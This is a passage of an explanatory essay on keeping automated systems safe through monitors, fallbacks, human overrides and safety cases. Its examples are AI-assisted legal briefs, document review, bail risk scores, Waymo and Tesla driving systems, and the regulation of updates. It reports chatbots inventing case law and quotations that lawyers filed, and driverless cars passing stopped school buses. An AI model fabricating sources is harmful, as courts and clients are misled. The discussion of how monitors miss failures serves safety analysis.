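A lawyer who is warned about an error may still choose a bad fallback. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000. The clerk had served as a working monitor, but the lawyer's fallback was the same model that had made the errors. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did something similar in 2023. When the court questioned the cases they had cited, they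 submitted copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also invented.

Demir notes that California's bar and the Texas Supreme Court have proposed rules that spell out the duty. The Texas rule would treat a signature as a statement that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. This would make it easier to punish a lawyer afterwards, but fabricated material would still reach the court if nobody checked the document before filing.

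A court could build a fail-safe for step 1 by having its filing software look up every citation and hold back any document containing a citation it cannot find. If the database were incomplete, the software would also hold back correct filings, and a litigant who misses a deadline can lose the case. A milder version would accept the document, mark the doubtful citation for the judge and give the filer a few days to supply the judgment. This would help people without lawyers most, because many of them do not know that a chatbot can invent cases. Free access to judgments does not prevent the problem by itself. Canada has a free national database, yet 83% of the Canadian decisions on AI misuse that researchers examined concerned people who represented themselves.

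### Document review and the elusion test

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands. Lawyers often use a ranking model to avoid reading them all:

1. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The model learns from these marks and ranks the remaining documents.
3. Lawyers read the highest-ranked documents and mark them, and the model learns from the new marks.
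4. When few relevant documents still appear, the lawyers stop and discard the rest unread.

In document review, the model learns directly from human feedback, and its dangerous error is discarding a relevant document. To estimate how many relevant documents were discarded, lawyers use an elusion test, reading a random sample of the discarded pile. Suppose they discard 100,000 documents, sample 1,500 and find none that is relevant. If a share p of the pile were relevant, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1500. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%, consistent with the 3/n rule for a sample of n documents. With 95% confidence, the pile therefore contains at most about 200 relevant documents. Finding one relevant document in the sample would raise the limit to about 320.

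Whether 200 missed documents are acceptable depends on how many the lawyers found. If they found 10,000, they have at least 98% of the total, but if they found 200, they may have only half. The test also counts every document equally, although a single missed email can decide a case. To lower the limit to 20 documents, the lawyers would have to read about 15,000.

The conformal bounds described earlier no longer hold when new cases differ from the recorded ones. The elusion test avoids this problem because lawyers sample from the same set of documents that the result describes. They also sample before handing anything over, so they can resume the search if the sample contains too many relevant documents. They have to draw another sample if new documents arrive or the model changes the ranking.

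The result still depends on the person who reads the sample. If the reader overlooks half of the relevant documents, a sample of 1,500 documents is only as informative as one of 750, and the true limit is 400 missed documents. People often disagree about relevance. Ellen Voorhees (2000) found that pairs of trained assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either had marked as relevant.

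The same lawyers may also train the model and read the sample of discarded documents. If they do not know that "the picnic" was a code name for a secret meeting, they will mark emails about it as irrelevant, the model will learn to rank such emails low, and the lawyers will make the same mistake when they read the sample. Another reader helps only if they know more about the case. Someone who knows that a document came from the discarded pile also expects it to be irrelevant. In a 2018 price-fixing case against US chicken producers, the court's protocol countered this bias by mixing discarded documents with ones that reviewers had already marked, and hiding the earlier decisions from the person who checked them.

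The elusion test does not detect the opposite error, in which lawyers hand over a confidential message between lawyer and client. A court can order the other side to return it, but the other side may already have read it. Lawyers therefore need a separate check on the documents they are about to disclose.

### When judges override a risk score

Before a trial, many US judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. These scores are predictions with fixed weights, not policies trained on human feedback, but they are useful evidence here because judges may override the accompanying recommendation and court records show when they did.

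Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million cases there and found that judges changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Releases rose only slightly, and so did missed court dates and arrests before trial. Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of release without a cash payment more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level.

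It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because if the score favours release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) addressed this problem by comparing judges with similar cases but different release rates. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

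It is difficult to reduce errors by overriding recommendations. When there are only two options, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the reversed recommendations were wrong. If 10% of all recommendations are wrong, the judge has to pick out cases in which the error rate is more than five times the average. If the judge instead reverses 150 of 1,000 recommendations at random, about 15 reversals correct an error and 135 create one, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 220.

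A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that showing judges the Public Safety Assessment did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the assessment alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to a judge. The two studies used different tools in different courts, so neither shows how often human overrides help in general. They do show that decisions may not improve when people have the right to override an algorithm, which rules such as the EU's duty of human oversight are meant to secure.

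Judges also have to consider more than accuracy. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia and found that judges were often lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Many of these decisions would count as mistakes if reoffending were the only measure, but a judge may reasonably consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old.

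Courts could learn more if judges recorded a reason for every override. They could then compare reoffending among released defendants for each reason, and separate disagreements about risk from disagreements about fairness. When a judge detained someone against the recommendation, courts would still have to estimate the outcome of release from similar defendants whom other judges released.

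## How a monitored system is assured and kept assured

A safeguard can weaken in use even if nobody alters the software, as happened when Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old bail habits. Premise 5 requires the first four premises to keep holding in the deployed system, so it covers this kind of drift as well as updates.

### A small safety case

Developers argue for such a claim in a safety case. According to Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, a safety case covers the system, the development methods, the metrics and the test results. Waymo adds that a company has to justify its acceptance criteria, because passing a test that is too easy means little.

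Suppose a developer makes this claim about the policy in the first section's example: on the mapped streets of one city, at up to 54 km/h, the policy's dangerous failures cause harm at most once in a million hours. The policy fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so at most 1% of its failures may get past the monitor and fallback. The developer allots a quarter of that 1% to each of the first four premises:

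| Premise | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules leave out at most 0.25% of dangerous failures | Each known type of crash has a matching rule | Crash databases; failures from test drives, sorted by rule |
| 2 | The monitor misses at most 0.25%, or flags them too late | It caught every failure in a large test | 1,200 simulated failures of this policy version; timing tests on the car's own computer |
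| 3 | The fallback cannot prevent harm in at most 0.25% | The car brakes early enough for the worst road surface | Braking tests on wet roads with a full load and worn tyres |
| 4 | Shared causes disable the monitor or fallback in at most 0.25% | The braking monitor uses a laser, the policy uses cameras | A list of shared parts; tests in fog, spray and glare |
| 5 | All this is true of the version on the road | Each release repeats the tests, and fleet data can overturn the result | Version records; release tests; monthly counts of missed dangers |

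If a monitor catches all 1,200 policy failures in a test, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.25% on its miss rate, at 95% confidence. The policy would have to drive for 12 million hours to fail that many times, so the developer has to simulate most of the failures. The safety case then needs a further claim, backed by its own evidence, that the simulator resembles the road closely enough.

The 1% total also relies on all four limits being correct. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%, so the developer can claim the total with only 80% confidence. For 95% confidence in the total, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each limit, which requires about 1,750 failures without a miss instead of 1,200.

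The claim for premise 1 is the hardest to support, because nobody can randomly sample dangers that nobody has thought of. The developer can only count how often test drives and crash reports reveal a danger that no rule covers, and treat each one as a warning that there are more.

Waymo sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. The table above leaves out the last kind, which includes the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut. A fuller case would include the claim that remote staff can answer every car's request in time, supported by a simulation of the whole fleet.

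### What the standards ask for

Five standards bear on a case like this one:

| Standard | Danger it addresses | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Rate each hazard, and develop the parts that control it with matching rigour |
| ISO 21448 | A system that works as designed but copes badly with a situation, and foreseeable misuse | Search for the situations that trigger this, including unknown ones |
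| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors that come from machine learning | Set safety requirements for the model and its data, and monitor it after release |
| UL 4600 | An autonomous product as a whole | Write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and track indicators that test its claims in service |
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft functions too complex to verify | Bound them with a verified monitor and recovery function |

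ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a loose camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as glare that hides a lorry from a working camera or a driver who falls asleep because the car drives well. Learned policies mostly cause the second kind. None of the five standards specifies how many test miles would show that a car is safe.

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid harm. At the highest rating, automotive safety integrity level D (ASIL D), engineers have to trace the software back to written requirements and test it thoroughly against them, which they cannot do for millions of learned parameters.

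The standard lets developers avoid this by splitting a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. One permitted split assigns the full ASIL D requirement to one component and leaves the other with ordinary quality management. A developer can therefore build the braking monitor and the brakes to ASIL D and keep a policy that nobody could certify at that level. ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft, making the Simplex architecture a certification practice. The complex function may do most of the flying, while engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the standard required for the hazard.

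The split depends on independence, so it assumes premise 4. It protects mainly against errors in building the monitor, not against dangers missing from the specification. The policy's quality still matters, because with the same monitor, a policy that fails 100 times as often causes harm 100 times as often.

Supervised and driverless cars differ in the third part of the rating, which is whether someone can still avoid the harm. A developer of a Level 2 system can give a hazard a lower rating because the driver is there to brake. That lower rating depends on the driver paying attention, and it doesn't apply to a car without pedals.

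### How many miles would show that a car is safe

A developer could try to skip the argument and let the car prove itself by driving. Suppose fatal events happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of none in M miles is e^(−rM). To reject the rate r with 95% confidence, the developer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−rM) = 0.05, so M = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

According to NHTSA's early estimates, about 1.1 people died per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2025. The required distance is therefore 3 / 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles.

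That would only show that the car is no worse than the average driver. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. If the car is 20% safer, the developer needs about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating an improvement.

Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take 16 months to drive 273 million miles and 25 years to drive 5 billion. The developer would update the software many times in either period, so the miles would come from many versions, most of them no longer in use.

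### Waymo's crash record

Crashes that injure people are far more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five cities up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

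The baseline is human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and Waymo (2026) counts every crash regardless of who was at fault. This avoids arguments about blame but includes crashes that no software could have prevented. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo's mileage has just reached the distance required by the formula for miles without a death, but Waymo cannot use that formula because its record includes such deaths.

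An earlier analysis, which compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles, has passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports that injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians, by 82% for cyclists and motorcyclists, and by 96% at junctions.

These differences are large, and there are now enough injury crashes that chance is not a plausible explanation, but there are doubts about the comparison. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to other places (Quartz, 2026). Many human crashes go unreported, so researchers have to estimate part of the baseline. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo produces the analysis itself, although it relies on crashes that it must report to NHTSA.

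The greater difficulty for premise 5 is that the record is cumulative. Three months earlier, at 220 million miles, Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes. About four fifths of the miles behind the latest figure were already counted in the earlier one. Because both figures are rounded, the reduction in the latest quarter could have been anywhere from 77% to 87% if the human baseline did not change. A decline to 77% would mean over a quarter more injury crashes per mile than before, with no change in the headline figure.

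The record also covers the policy, monitor, fallback and remote staff together. It is good evidence that the combination worked in these cities, but it cannot show which part prevented a given crash. A developer who wants to replace one part therefore cannot tell from it how much safety depended on that part.

### A failure that crash figures did not reveal

US drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, someone filmed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count 19 similar incidents that school year. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

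Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not appear in the injury figures. Waymo's cars could have 82% fewer injury crashes and still repeatedly break a rule meant to protect children. The rule is easy to write in temporal logic, and a monitor that could recognise the lights and the sign could have checked it. If a check on traffic law like the one in Waymo's present validation layer was running at the time, it failed to prevent these manoeuvres.

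UL 4600's safety performance indicators are meant for this kind of problem. Each indicator attaches a measurable limit to a claim in the safety case, for example that the cars pass a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the case, even if no one was injured. In Austin, the school district had the indicator that detected the problem.

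The recall also shows why a repair needs new evidence. At least five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software, and those five violations within weeks were enough to show that the first repair had failed. By January 2026 the district had counted more than 20 incidents, and the NTSB opened its own investigation. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation to support a limit of one violation per 1,000 encounters.

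### Why retraining weakens old evidence

Retraining a policy on takeovers or ratings can change what it does everywhere, whereas an ordinary software repair changes a few lines and engineers can work out which tests it affects. A retrained policy that changes lanes earlier or waits longer at junctions reaches different states and fails in different ones. The monitor's measured miss rate is an average over the old policy's failures, so it may be wrong for the new policy even if the monitor is unchanged.

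Suppose the old policy had 1,000 dangerous failures in a test. In 800 of them it approached an obstacle too fast, and the monitor missed 0.5%. In the other 200 it overtook when it should not have, and the monitor missed 3%. Drivers' takeovers then teach the policy to brake earlier and also to overtake more readily:

| Type of failure | Monitor's miss rate | Old policy: failures (missed) | New policy: failures (missed) |
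|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching an obstacle | 0.5% | 800 (4) | 200 (1) |
| Overtaking | 3% | 200 (6) | 400 (12) |
| All | 1% before, 2.2% after | 1,000 (10) | 600 (13) |

The new policy fails 40% less often, but the number of failures the monitor misses rises by 30%, from 10 to 13. A developer who applied the miss rate measured on the old policy would expect only 6. The conformal bounds described earlier also no longer hold, because they too were calibrated on the old policy.

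To correct the estimate, the developer has to let the new policy drive in simulation or with a supervisor, then collect its failures and measure the monitor on them. Replaying old recordings will not correct it, because they contain the situations that the old policy got into, many of which the new policy would have left earlier or never entered.

Some evidence remains valid after the policy is updated. The braking tests for premise 3 still apply as long as the monitor triggers braking within the tested range of speeds and road surfaces. A Simplex proof remains fully valid because it covers any action the policy might propose. This is a strong argument for simple monitors based on physical rules, even though they interrupt more harmless driving. A learned monitor may perform better in testing, but the evidence for it stops being valid each time the policy is updated.

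After release, the developer can introduce a new version gradually and compare its record with the old one's. At a rate of about 185 injury crashes per 270 million miles, Waymo's whole fleet would have about 11 in four weeks. An update that doubled the rate would raise that to about 21, and the company would probably notice. Rarer harms would take years to show up, so the developer has to watch for their precursors, such as hard braking, interventions by the monitor and traffic violations.

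### How regulators deal with updates and oversight

The rules in force or on their way differ in who judges an update and in who should catch the policy's mistakes:

| Rules | Who judges an update | Who should catch mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer and the approval authority; negotiators are still working on thresholds | The vehicle |
| Dutch approval of Tesla's system | The Dutch regulator | The driver |
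| US vehicle rules | The manufacturer, with checks afterwards | The driver or the vehicle |
| US change control plans for medical devices | The manufacturer, within limits agreed in advance | Usually a clinician or patient |
| EU AI Act | The provider, if it described the change at the first assessment | A person who can override or stop the system |

The US vehicle rules are the exception. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, European regulators approve a vehicle before it goes on the road, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the US regulator checks them once they are in use.

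### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles in advance, and the other, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States. Both are based on a safety case. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance threshold.

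Under the new global rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and they must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform. They must also show that their simulators are credible and that the driving system performs at least as well as a competent human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month of adoption.

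The part that matters most for premise 5 is unfinished. The group's remaining tasks include "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of in-service monitoring, according to a May 2026 status report summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA, the motoring federation, also regards the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as a final validation of the technology.

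### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

A separate rule, UN Regulation 171, covers systems that a driver supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving does not comply with it, so the company applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. This article allows new technology that conflicts with existing rules, if the applicant demonstrates at least equivalent safety. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its evidence, requests five exemptions:

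1. On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver.
2. It may do the same on other roads.
3. It may start a manoeuvre even when it has detected an inattentive driver or is already warning one.
4. It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. It may exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to keep up with traffic.

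The third request is the hardest to reconcile with the five-premise argument, because the driver is the fallback. Tesla replies that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver, but that is almost 13 million lane changes. The request still has some merit, because a car that stays in a lane that is about to end can also cause a crash.

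RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, for the Netherlands only. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff made more than 1,000 test runs, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had experts review the statistics. They compared test cars that had driven 1.8 million km in Europe with European Teslas that did not have the system.

Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision for which the system was to blame. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. In Tesla's US figures, manually driven cars with active safety features go about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, eight times as far. So the European test miles cannot by themselves show that the system is as safe as those cars when it comes to major collisions.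 Also, the test drivers were Tesla's own engineers, who are likely to supervise more carefully than customers do.

Tesla fills the gap with data from nearly 2 billion North American miles from 2025, and with data on more frequent events such as emergency braking. It acknowledges that the fleet figures do not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use the automation in easier conditions. RDW states that the American and European software versions are not comparable. If that is right, the North American data, which is the largest body of evidence, describes a different product from the one used in Europe.

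Finland's transport agency raised a more practical doubt, that intervening can be hard for the driver. Traficom (2026) calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk, but notes that a driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to take hold of it, possibly while it is turning. The driver may also have to anticipate a mistake by a system that reacts faster than a person. The agency still viewed the system positively overall, and Finland has since recognised the approval.

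The approved system has already changed several times. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. After German objections, Tesla cut this to 10% and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW classed these as minor changes in November, so the approval stayed valid on the same terms. A further update gives warnings earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

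An engineer can easily verify a lower speed margin. Retraining the network is harder to verify, because the menu, manual and list of functions can stay the same while the car behaves differently at every junction. A regulator that judged updates by their visible features would class the most consequential ones as minor. RDW has some protection against this because it now requires reports monthly instead of yearly. In June it reported about 24 million km on Dutch roads without a "relevant" incident. If "relevant" includes every serious crash, this supports an upper limit of one serious crash per 8 million km for the car and its driver together.

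Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval individually. Cook's article *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* reports that Italy was the twelfth country to permit the system. Approval for the whole EU needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. If the vote succeeds, the Commission must adapt the ordinary rules so that other manufacturers can use the same technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years.

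### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices agree on future updates in advance. Congress authorised these predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the agency's guidance on devices that use AI asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release
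- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer needs no new application to release an update that follows it. For an insulin-dosing policy, the plan might allow retraining on new patients' data if the new version doses at least as accurately as the current one on a reserved test set. The plan would not cover extending the device to children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

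This suits learned policies because it commits the manufacturer to a test before anyone knows the result. But a manufacturer that tries one version after another on the same reserved data will eventually find one that passes by luck, so the protocol should require fresh data. For a monitored device, it should also require measuring the monitor's misses again. An update tested only for dose accuracy could pass and still make the whole system worse, as the improved policy did in the overtaking example.

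### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The last requirement can be met only if a safe state exists, which is premise 3. A program that helps a judge research the law has a safe state, but an automatic device that controls a patient's blood pressure may not.

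The article sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Given the experiments with radiologists and the studies of judges' overrides, this is a serious gap. A provider could satisfy much of the article with a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still have overseers who approve most of the system's mistakes.

The Act treats updates much as the FDA's plans do. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described at the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. Other major changes may need one.

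These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include assisting judges, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 will apply to them only through later changes to those rules.

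### Whether a safety case is evidence or advocacy

All these arrangements depend on documents that the developer writes about its own product. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

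The standard example of a harmful safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the engineers who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the one that destroyed the aircraft. People who might have looked for the fault didn't, because they believed someone already had.

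Tesla's summary contains a smaller example of the problem. Its engineers found that over 90% of drivers in European test cars glanced at a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed a lane line. Tesla concludes that the system does not make drivers complacent, but that does not follow from the finding, because these were engineering drivers whose job was to watch. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* addresses a different question, how drivers behave after weeks or months of use, and objects that ETSC knows of no adequate assessment of that risk.

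Defenders of safety cases can answer that this flaw is visible only because Tesla wrote its claim next to the evidence. A table of crash rates contains no argument, so nobody can check it for a weak step. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that developers also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and show how they dealt with each one. For the table at the start of this section, a defeater for premise 4 would be that heavy spray blinds the cameras and the laser at the same time. The developer would then have to test in spray before completing the case.

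This helps only if the person looking for defeaters has a reason to find them. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor, but the developer usually pays the assessor. RDW is better placed because it ran its own tests. *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026) reports that RDW has rejected the accusation that Tesla misled it. Outsiders cannot determine whether Tesla misled RDW, because Tesla asked for the safety file behind the approval to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). RDW confirms that it cannot always release what manufacturers tell it in confidence.

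A safety case is evidence to the extent that its claims could have been shown to be false. Developers can make this easier to judge by publishing, before release, the findings that would lead them to withdraw each claim. In Austin, for example, the school district could have checked for such findings without confidential data, by using its bus cameras to count how often Waymo cars encountered school buses and how often they failed to stop.
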